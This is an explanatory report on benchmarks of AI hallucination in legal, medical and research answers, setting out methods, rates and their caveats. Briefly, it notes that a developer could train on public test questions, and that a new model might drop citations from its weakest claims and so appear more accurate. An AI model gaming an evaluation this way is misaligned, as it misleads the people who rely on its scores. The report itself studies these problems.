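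The prompt may make models look more careful than they are in everyday use, since few users tell a model that abstaining is better than being wrong. Naboulsi's experiments with citations showed that such an instruction can change a model's behavior considerably.

Leaked questions are a smaller concern for now. When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions. The scores correlated at 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average, so the two sets are about equally hard. Models that existed before the launch had little chance to train on the newly published questions, but later models can. If one of them does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developer probably trained it on the public ones.

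### HalluHard: checking whether citations support claims

AA-Omniscience tests one fact at a time, whereas a lawyer or doctor is more likely to want an explanation with sources and then ask about the details. HalluHard, which researchers in Switzerland and Germany released in February 2026, tests conversations of this kind. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and academic research, and 200 on coding (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026, *HALLUHARD*).

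Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal AI tools, and 50 are new and modeled on California bar exams. One is whether a witness can testify about a defendant's stated plan to visit his mother the next day. For medicine, GPT-5-mini wrote exam-style questions from published guidelines, such as those of NICE, the British body that sets clinical care standards. One is how protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer. Domain experts reviewed the questions.

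After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question based on the conversation. It does this twice, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

An automated system then checks the citations in four steps:

1. A language model extracts individual claims along with the sources cited for them.
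2. The system searches the web for each source, up to five times, until it has enough evidence.
3. It downloads web pages and PDFs in full and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5-mini judges whether the cited source exists as described and whether its text supports the claim.

A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either part of the last step, so the system detects both fabricated references and misgrounding. SAFE, an earlier and widely used checker, uses only the short snippets a search engine returns, so it can miss evidence deeper in a document.

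To test the system, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten responses. The students agreed on 92.5% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The system's decisions matched their consensus 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. All ten responses were about academic research, so the system's accuracy on court decisions and medical guidelines could be different.

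Programmers rarely cite sources, so for coding the judge reads the whole response and marks it as hallucinated if the code tries to install, import or call something that doesn't exist. The coding rates are therefore percentages of responses, while the other rates are percentages of claims.

### HalluHard results by field, search and turn

Even the best configuration at publication, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%.

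| Model | Legal | Medical | Research | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 72.7% | 79.4% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 46.9% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
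| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

In the medical figures, a correct statement about a cancer drug counts as hallucinated if the guideline the model cites doesn't contain it. The 93% for GPT-5 is therefore not the share of its medical statements that were false. A true statement with a citation that doesn't support it may be a minor nuisance for a doctor who already knows the drug, but it is a serious error for someone relying on the citation to justify a treatment.

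OpenAI's newer models hallucinated less in every field. From GPT-5-thinking to GPT-5.2-thinking, the rate fell by 29% in law but only 12% in medicine.

Search helped most in medicine and research. In law, it cut Opus 4.5's rate by about 12 percentage points, while GPT-5.2-thinking's rose slightly from 33.5% to 35.6%. That rise could easily be due to chance. To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 questions in each of the three citation-based fields and checked up to five claims per response, for at most 1,500 claims. The margin of error on a rate of 33.5% would be between about 2.4 and 9 percentage points, depending on how strongly the claims within each conversation were correlated.

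The type of error also changed. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues separately report how often references failed the check. Subtracting that rate from the total gives the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them.

| Share of all claims (research questions) | Bad reference | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6% | 46% |
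| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | 23% |

Search reduced GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucinations almost entirely by improving its references. It barely changed how often the model cited a real source that didn't support the claim. As a result, the share of hallucinated claims that cited a real source rose from 63% without search to 88% with it. Checking only that the cited papers existed would have caught more than a third of the errors without search but only about an eighth with it, and finding the rest would have required reading the sources.

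Part of the difference between the two models may come from what they cite. Fan and colleagues found that GPT more often retrieved research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages. The models couldn't open PDFs from search results, so they often cited papers they couldn't read in full. An encyclopedia page is easier for a model to quote accurately, but a judge or a hospital committee would usually prefer the original source.

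Hallucination rates in the three fields with citations rose in later turns. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, and found that between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. In coding, the rate fell, apparently because the user's questions became narrower. A lawyer who needs another citation after a long conversation with a model may therefore do better to ask for it in a new conversation.

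Reasoning also affected hallucination rates, but more reasoning did not always lower them. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings tested. GPT-5.2 also cited more sources as its effort increased, from 647 different references with no reasoning to 920 at high effort, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

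HalluHard extracts only claims that come with a citation, so a new model version that stopped citing sources for its least reliable claims would appear more accurate, even if nobody intended the change. A drop in the number of claims checked can be a sign of this. Opus 4.5's legal answers yielded 1,184 claims at low effort, compared with 1,454 at high effort.

Fan and colleagues also tested models on 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and research papers and others about invented ones. Models abstained more often when the item was entirely invented and hallucinated more about the obscure real ones. A law firm that tests a new model by asking about made-up cases may therefore underestimate how often it misdescribes little-known real decisions.

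### Vectara's leaderboard and grounded summaries

Vectara, a company that builds AI search and question-answering tools, tests models by asking each one to summarize the same set of documents using only the facts in them. Vectara's detector, a small language model trained only for this task, scores how well each document supports its summary, from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara publishes the share of summaries that fail, which is a response-level rate.

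A single small detector takes little compute to run, which makes it practical to test new models soon after release, but its mistakes affect every score. It detects only unsupported content, so it misses omissions and any errors that a summary copies from its source.

Vectara's original documents were short, and many were news articles. By 2025 the leading models made so few errors on them that their scores barely differed. In November 2025, Vectara switched to a larger set with much longer documents, including legal, medical and financial ones. Several leading models that had made errors in only a few percent of the old summaries made errors in more than 10% of the new ones.

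The new documents were harder, and these models had not deteriorated. Longer summaries also raise the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim, even if the model is just as accurate on each claim. If 0.5% of claims are unsupported and errors are independent, going from four claims per summary to 20 raises that share from about 2% to about 10%.

The new rates are more relevant to someone who summarizes contracts or annual reports, but they can't be used to extend a trend line that began with the old documents. Fan and colleagues object more broadly that grounded tests partly measure how well a model follows the instruction to use only the document. A bank that wants summaries of its own filings needs that ability, though measuring it may be a flaw in a test of what models know.

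### Why rankings disagree

The results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, show how far apart two tests can be.

| | AA-Omniscience accuracy | AA-Omniscience guessing rate | HalluHard average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 39% | 81% | 64.8% |

Haiku's guessing rate on AA-Omniscience was less than a third of GPT-5's, but Haiku hallucinated more than GPT-5 on HalluHard. Each model's settings may have differed between the two tests, but the test formats plausibly explain the reversal. AA-Omniscience encourages models to abstain, and Haiku often did. HalluHard requires a full explanation with citations, and models abstain much less in long answers than in short ones. Haiku was therefore more likely to hallucinate when it had to write at length about subjects it knew little about.

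Error rates also depend on a test's difficulty, even among tests of factual claims. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models can have error rates as low as about 1% without web search on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. GPT-5-thinking's average error rate was about 65 times as high on HalluHard, which is designed to cover obscure details and requires sources.

A developer and an outside evaluator can report very different hallucination rates for the same model. In its launch announcement, OpenAI first listed GPT-6 Astra's rate as 4.2%, then as 2% later the same day. Six days after the launch, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51%. OpenAI was probably counting misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, while Artificial Analysis counted guesses at hard questions, so the results don't contradict each other.

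The order of two models can change even within one benchmark. On HalluHard, GPT-5.2-thinking hallucinated less than Opus 4.5 on legal questions without search (33.5% against 44.8%) but far more on medical questions with search (48.8% against 29.2%). A law firm that blocks web access and a clinic that allows it could reasonably choose different models from the same leaderboard.

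## Legal answers checked against case law

Courts publish their decisions, so anyone with access to a legal database can check most of what a model writes about them. HalluHard's legal questions test whether a cited source supports a claim, but a real decision that supports the claim can still be useless to a lawyer if a later court overruled it or if it comes from a state whose decisions don't bind the judge.

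### What a checker looks for

Lawyers cite past cases to show that a court has already decided a point. A decision's holding is the part that settles the legal question and that later courts may have to follow. A full citation gives the case's name, the volume and page where the decision begins, and the page that supports the lawyer's point.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts false citations into five types, based on errors in real court filings. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes a sixth type, found in legal research tools, which it calls inapplicable authority. This is law that a court has since overturned or that comes from the wrong court, statute or jurisdiction. The examples in this table come from the two studies.

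| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | A filing cites *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974), which does not exist |
| Do the name and volume match? | A model cites *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, but the case there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* |
| Is the page right? | A citation gives page 511 instead of page 514 |
| Does the quotation match? | "Carve-outs" becomes "exclusions" inside the quotation marks |
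| Does the holding support the claim? | A research tool cites *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held |
| Is it still the law, and does it apply here? | A research tool presents *Arturo D.* as good law and cites *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it |

For the last check, a lawyer has to look up later decisions and know which courts bind which. Magesh and colleagues consider misgrounding potentially more dangerous than an invented case because it is harder to spot. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that a real citation doesn't make a claim reliable, because a dissent, a district court decision and a controlling statute can't support the same kind of claim.

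Liu and colleagues tested whether software could do the checking by planting errors in excerpts from court briefs and giving GPT-5 tools to search for them. The model found 84% of the errors, including 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented holdings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers, which free databases often lack. About three in five of its flags were false alarms.

Even a case's existence can be hard to confirm. The test included 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of them as invented, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. An evaluator who relied on such a checker could mistake a new model's real but more obscure citations for invented ones.

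### Questions about real cases

The first large test of legal hallucinations, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), used models without search. It sampled 5,000 cases each from the US district courts, the federal courts of appeals and the Supreme Court, and put 14 kinds of question about them to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, making more than 800,000 queries. The easiest questions asked whether a case existed or which court decided it. Harder ones asked for a quotation or the year a later decision overruled the case, and the hardest asked for its central holding.

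Dahl and colleagues could check answers to nine of the 14 kinds of question against legal databases. Hallucination rates on these questions ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Abstentions did not count as hallucinations, but the models rarely abstained.

Dahl and colleagues had no ready answer key for the other five kinds of question, so they asked each question twice, at a temperature that let the answers vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one answer had to be false. Using this method, they report hallucination rates of at least 59% for questions about a case's core legal issue and 63% for its central holding.

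"Large Legal Fictions" describes the hallucination rates it estimates from contradictions as lower bounds, because the method misses any error that a model repeats. GPT-4, for instance, tended to say that a case had ended at the Supreme Court, although many cases then return to a lower court. But a contradiction shows only that at least one of two answers is false. If a model contradicts itself on 63% of questions, only about 32% of its answers are guaranteed to be false. This doesn't affect the range of 58% to 88%, which comes from checking answers against case law databases.

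Models could also pass or fail some of the questions by favoring one answer. The main test of whether a case existed used only real cases, and the models tended to answer yes for any case. Another task was to judge whether two decisions agreed. They did in 57% of the pairs, so a model that always answered "agree" would have been wrong 43% of the time, while the tested models were wrong about half the time.

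All four models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. Error rates for every model except Llama 2 dropped sharply on the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases. A model that does well on famous cases may therefore be unreliable on the local decisions that matter in most lawsuits.

The study also compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4 hallucinated less, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 10 for GPT-3.5. A lawyer deciding which answers to check would therefore have found GPT-4's confidence a less reliable guide.

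### Legal research products

Companies that sell legal databases responded to hallucinations with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a tool searches the database and gives a language model the documents it finds. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said the technique reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh and colleagues tested these claims with 202 questions. Of these, 80 concerned general legal research, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. One question asked whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, a group of four states, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not later select the ones the tools got wrong.

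People with legal expertise then marked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, such as an overruled case. They counted refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that had no citations. Another rater marked 48 answers without seeing the original marks and agreed on 41 (85.4%, kappa 0.77). With only 48 answers, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

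| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

GPT-4, which had no access to a database, hallucinated more often than any of the three. The last column, calculated from the others, shows why a low overall rate can mislead. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only practice guides, hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI because it often failed to give a complete answer. Nearly half of its complete answers were wrong.

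Westlaw's higher rate is partly explained by its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words with the same number of errors per word, and the errors were independent, about 26% of its answers would have contained at least one. That accounts for roughly half of the gap between its 17% rate and Westlaw's 33%.

The two tools also made different kinds of error. Inapplicable authority contributed to hallucinations in about 6% of all Lexis+ AI's answers and 8% of Westlaw's (38% and 23% of their hallucinated answers, respectively). Reasoning errors, such as attributing a defendant's statement to the court, affected about 5% of all Lexis+ AI's answers but 20% of Westlaw's. Most of Westlaw's extra errors seem to have come from misreading documents. One of its answers included the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a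 decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do.

Safeguards can make some errors harder to find. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations to cases that Westlaw marks as bad law but kept the sentences based on them. A lawyer would then have no citation to look up for the claims most likely to be false.

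### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, included Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool. In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that the Practical Law tool was not meant for researching primary law. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024).

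Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers added Westlaw's results in June. Westlaw's tool, the one intended for the job, was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often. Thomson Reuters claimed an accuracy of "approximately 90%", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024). Counting every incomplete answer as accurate would raise Westlaw's accuracy in the study only from 42% to 67%, so the company must have used easier questions, more lenient marking or both. Magesh and colleagues deliberately made their questions difficult and don't offer their rates as estimates for everyday use.

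LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower rate and the researchers had defined hallucination broadly. Its promise covered only linked citations, which lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that by this standard, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would never hallucinate.

LexisNexis also said it had fixed many of the problems in a new version of its system, released in late April 2024, after the tests. This may be true, but it can't be confirmed from the study. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, still reports the spring 2024 results. The researchers had already noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during their tests, and could not tell whether the cause was a new underlying model or LexisNexis's own engineering.

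### A comparison with lawyers

Error rates for AI tools are easier to interpret next to those of lawyers doing the same work. *VLAIR*, an October 2025 legal research report from the benchmarking company Vals AI, gave about 200 questions from large law firms to ChatGPT, three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of practicing lawyers. The lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

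The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialized products (80%), but it scored an average of six points lower on sources. It beat them on sources only for questions that required the latest information, probably because it could search the open web.

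An answer could lose points for an invented case, a weak source or a missing detail, so these scores are not hallucination rates. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost points partly because they wrote shorter answers. The result therefore doesn't show that lawyers make more false statements than ChatGPT, or how often lawyers who use ChatGPT make them.

Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions involving more than one jurisdiction than on the rest, although ChatGPT's score was no lower. Vals AI tested each product once, in July 2025, so its report can't show whether newer versions handle such questions better.

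The report also omits the two largest vendors, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Vals AI lets companies withdraw their products before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. If the vendors that withdraw tend to have poor results, the published scores will be higher than those of the market as a whole.

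### Newer models on the same prompts

Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring change across versions. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The prompts asked for legal documents like those in which courts had found AI errors. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw.

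About 25% of the GPT-3.5 models' citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. At the models' average of about 11 citations per document, GPT-4o's rate would produce one false citation in roughly every seven documents, and GPT-5.1's would produce about five in the same number of documents. The real difference is probably larger, because newer models cited more cases per document.

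Comparing GPT-5.1 with the best of the earlier models exaggerates the rise somewhat, since the lowest of several rates is probably low partly by luck. But luck can't easily explain a fivefold difference (p = 0.001). If anything, the prompts should have favored the newer model, because they resembled tasks on which older models had failed.

The rise may be due to newer models citing less famous cases. Other courts had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for the GPT-4o models. But the GPT-4o models had the lowest error rates, so this can't be the whole explanation.

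The study counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name and volume did not match. It counted a real case as correct even if the model cited it for something the court never held. The figures therefore don't measure whether GPT-5.1 made that error more or less often than GPT-4o.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested something closer to misgrounding, using questions from CaseHOLD. In each question, the model reads a passage from a court opinion and must choose the holding of a cited case from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. In those questions, a model that chose any of the holdings was attributing the wrong one to the cited case.

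| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the original questions | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| Chose a holding when none was right | 85.6% | 67.1% |
| Chose "none" when a holding was right | 2.1% | 2.8% |

On this test, OpenAI's newer small model was better than the older one at finding the right holding and at recognizing when it was missing, but it still chose a wrong holding two times out of three when it should have chosen none. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the six chatbot-style models, made this mistake 37.8% of the time. Demir used low reasoning settings and mostly inexpensive models, so larger models that reason for longer might do better.

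A second model can catch some of these errors. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when a much cheaper model, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, chose the same one. Wrong holdings fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions, while unnecessary referrals to a person rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model is worth using if a wrong holding is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary referral (9.7 ÷ 9.0), as it surely is for a lawyer who could face sanctions.

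### Whether the errors have changed in kind

As models invent fewer cases, misgrounded citations, outdated law and law from the wrong jurisdiction could make up a larger share of their remaining errors. Many of the errors that Magesh and colleagues found in legal research tools involved real documents, which fits this pattern, but they compared different products rather than versions of the same one.

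In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same 317 questions about written law, covering the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and a French-language civil code. Each model answered from passages found either by matching keywords (BM25) or by matching meaning (E5). The study distinguished false claims that contradicted the evidence from those that merely lacked support.

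| Law and search method | Answers with a hallucinated claim, GPT-4 → GPT-5 | Answers with a contradicted claim, GPT-4 → GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, keywords | 30.9% → 20.1% | 14.7% → 10.7% |
| GDPR, meaning | 20.1% → 36.2% | 11.4% → 5.3% |
| Civil code, keywords | 15.5% → 8.3% | 20.8% → 16.6% |
| Civil code, meaning | 9.5% → 22.0% | 14.8% → 20.8% |

By the paper's definitions, every contradicted claim is also hallucinated, so the second column should never exceed the first. The second column is higher for the civil code with keyword search, which suggests that the columns are separate counts or that one contains a mistake.

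If the figures are roughly right, the upgrade to GPT-5 reduced errors with one search method and mostly increased them with the other. Only in the second row did hallucinations increase overall while contradictions decreased. A lawyer using that system would have more unsupported statements to check but fewer that misstate the regulation. But contradictory answers fell only from 17 to 8, and the civil code results with the same search method don't show the same shift. A firm that changes the model in its research tool can't assume that results from a different search system will apply.

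None of these studies has used a fixed set of case law questions to test whether newer versions fabricate less but make more of the subtler errors. Liu and colleagues held the prompts fixed but counted only invented and mismatched cases. Demir's test measures wrong holdings but gives models no chance to invent a case. HalluHard breaks errors down by type only for academic research questions. Court records are not enough to answer this either, because they depend on which errors judges and opponents notice. In a public tracker that Demir cites, 933 of 2,203 court matters involved a real authority cited for something it does not support.

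Lawyers could start with Liu and colleagues' documents, reading a random sample of the real cases that each model cited and recording whether each case supported the claim, was still good law and applied in the relevant court. With 200 citations per model, the margin of error on a misgrounding rate of 10% would be about four percentage points, so the sample could detect a doubling between versions but not a small rise. Covering all eight models would require checking 1,600 citations by hand.

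## Medical answers and notes scored by clinicians

Researchers ask clinicians to score models' medical output because, unlike a legal citation, a medical answer often can't be checked against a single document. Guidelines leave room for judgment, and the right answer depends heavily on the patient. The clinicians' scoring criteria vary by task.

| Task | What clinicians check the output against | Example of a harmful error |
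|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | Guidelines or an agreed answer | Telling a patient with chest pain to wait |
| Writing or summarizing a note | The patient's record or the recorded visit | Putting a blocked artery on the wrong side |
| Recommending treatment | Guidelines and specialists' judgment | Leaving out an urgent test |

Clinicians can grade harm in all three tasks, but some of the studies below don't grade it, and no two of the others use quite the same scale.

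### Answers to medical questions

In *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, Cao, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. They asked 36 questions that patients might have about a disease in which bone in the hip dies, once in English and once in Chinese. Two orthopedic specialists scored the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They counted a factual claim as a hallucination if it contradicted a chosen set of guidelines or had no support in them.

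The specialists graded safety separately, from 0 (no concern) to 3. Level 1 meant a minor omission that was unlikely to delay care or lead to unsafe behavior. They found hallucinations in 8 of 432 answers and level 1 omissions in 24, and graded none at level 2 or 3.

These results are encouraging, but the sample is too small to rank the models. GPT-5.6 Sol hallucinated in 2 of its 36 English answers and Fable 5 in none. Sol's true rate could be from about 1% to 19%, and Fable's could be as high as 8%. Cao and colleagues tested no older versions. Detecting a halving of Sol's 5.6% rate would take roughly 800 questions for each version if the results weren't paired.

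Older models seem to have done worse. In a study by Draelos and colleagues, which *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites, between 5% and 13% of answers to 222 patient questions were unsafe, depending on the model. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3. But the study used different questions and a different definition of "unsafe" from Cao and colleagues' study, so the contrast between their results is weak evidence of progress.

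An answer key identifies wrong exam answers, but clinicians still have to decide why they are wrong. In *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations*, Andrei, Giet and colleagues (2026) tested four models from late 2025 on multiple-choice questions and asked them to explain their choices. Two examiners then divided the errors into hallucinations, in which the model understood the question but gave false or unsupported medical information, and confusion, in which it misread an ambiguous question but reasoned sensibly.

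Examiners labelled 40 of GPT-5's answers to 219 questions from the European specialist diploma as hallucinated (18%) and 67 as confused (31%). If no answer received both labels, counting both kinds of error as hallucinations would give a rate of 49%. The examiners also appear to have looked for hallucinations only in answers that lost marks, so they would have missed invented explanations for correct choices. A trainee studying from those explanations would still have learned something false.

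### Notes and summaries

Because a clinical note is based on a record, clinicians can check each sentence in the note against the record to find hallucinations. To find omissions, they check whether each important fact in the record appears in the note. The hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the note, while the omission rate is a share of the facts that should have been in it.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Whether rates are measured per sentence or per note could alone explain much of a gap like this. If 1.47% of a model's sentences contained a hallucination and its notes were 30 sentences long, about 36% of the notes would contain at least one, assuming independent errors.

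The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries. Only two of the studies tested a model on data from an outside institution, and only one analyzed the risk to patients. A hospital therefore can't tell from most published rates for summaries how many errors could hurt someone.

Doctors' notes are a useful baseline because they contain errors too. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compared a model's notes with doctors' notes for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. Clinicians rated both on a scale of 1 to 5.

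| | Model's notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, average | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Completeness, average | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Patient safety, average | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Full marks for correctness | 98 of 150 ratings | 136 of 150 ratings |

Raters found some fault with correctness in 35% of their ratings of the model's notes, compared with 9% for the physicians' notes, although the average scores look close. An average safety score of 4.06 could come from many slightly flawed notes or from a few dangerous ones.

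The type of error affects how easily a reader can catch it. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested small models on reports of procedures to remove clots from the brain's arteries, and found hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. About 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side for the vessel, and 31% named the wrong reopened vessel. Both mistakes could be serious, but a doctor who checked those two details against the original report would catch about three-quarters of the errors. That check would no longer work for a new version that had the same hallucination rate but spread its errors across the whole summary.

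### Treatment recommendations

Guidelines often allow several treatments, so clinicians can disagree about whether a recommendation is wrong, let alone whether it is a hallucination. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, Dinç, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to write a treatment plan from a summary of each of 60 real cancer cases. Four senior radiation oncologists rated a two-line version of each plan and marked whether it contained a hallucination.

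| Way of counting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Individual ratings with a flag | 24 of 240 (10%) |
| Plans that at least one doctor flagged | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Plans that at least two doctors flagged | 0 of 60 (0%) |

All three rates come from the same ratings. No two doctors flagged the same plan. If each had flagged 10% of plans at random, two or more would have flagged the same plan about three times, so their agreement was slightly worse than chance (kappa −0.11).

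The doctors disagreed more about how to classify errors than about whether there was an error. Most of the flagged plans were plausible but departed from guidelines, usually by recommending too much treatment, and contained no invented drugs or references. For example, GPT-5 repeatedly suggested zoledronic acid, a drug that protects bone, every six months for three years. Doctors use that schedule for osteoporosis, but it is not recognized in cancer care. Three of the four raters called the suggestion incorrect, and only one called it a hallucination.

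Both labels are defensible, and the patient would get the same wrong treatment under either one. "Give this drug every six months" is advice, and it becomes a false statement of fact only if it implies that cancer guidelines support the schedule.

Dinç and colleagues conclude that hallucinations were rare and not a substantive concern. However, 19 of the 60 plans scored below 3 out of 4 for correctness, and five of those had major errors, such as the wrong radiotherapy or drug treatment. A developer could truthfully report that no plan had a hallucination that two experts agreed on, even though nearly a third of the plans needed correcting. The full plans may also have contained errors that the two-line versions left out.

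The study compared GPT-5 with older models only on a multiple-choice exam, where accuracy rose from 62% for GPT-3.5 to 79% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-5's treatment plans contained fewer hallucinations than GPT-4's would have.

A second study from the same specialty did compare models, and a newer model did worse than an older one. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, gave four models 19 published reports of radiation treatment incidents and asked each to find the causes and suggest improvements. Two medical physicists reviewed each analysis and marked whether it contained fabricated, irrelevant or inaccurate information that the report didn't support. On average, they found such information in 61% of o3's analyses, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4o, 29% for Grok 3 and 11%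 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

With only 19 incidents, the difference between o3 and GPT-4o is borderline (p = 0.047). But the physicists also judged a smaller share of o3's listed causes to be correct, 77% compared with 88% for GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own test, o3 also hallucinated more about people than the older o1 did. However, o3 is a reasoning model and GPT-4o is not, so the change from GPT-4o to o3 is not a simple version upgrade.

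Wang and colleagues didn't grade severity, but they describe the hallucinations as mostly minor, such as explanatory details the report didn't support, and say these rarely changed the suggested actions. The physicists also looked for any unsupported detail in a long analysis, while the oncologists read two lines, so o3's 61% is not six times as worrying as GPT-5's 10%.

Scoring can also mark a correct response as wrong. One of the 19 reports described a routine alert that had harmed nobody and involved no failure in the clinic's work. One model declined to analyze it and failed every measure, while the other three invented causes for an incident that hadn't happened. On review, the experts agreed with the model that had declined.

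### Severe harm and missing advice

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* measured hallucinations and omissions in advice on treating strokes. An omission can harm a patient even if everything in the treatment plan is true. Models working alone had a hallucination rate of 33.6% and an omission rate of 38.5%. A system in which several AI agents worked together reduced these to 20.6% and 24.5%.

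*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed test of omissions. The test, called NOHARM, has 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details altered to protect patients. For each case, the researchers listed plausible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9.

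| Rating | Should the model recommend it? | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | Yes | Leaving it out (severe, moderate or mild harm) |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Nothing |
| 3, 2 or 1 | No | Recommending it (mild, moderate or severe harm) |

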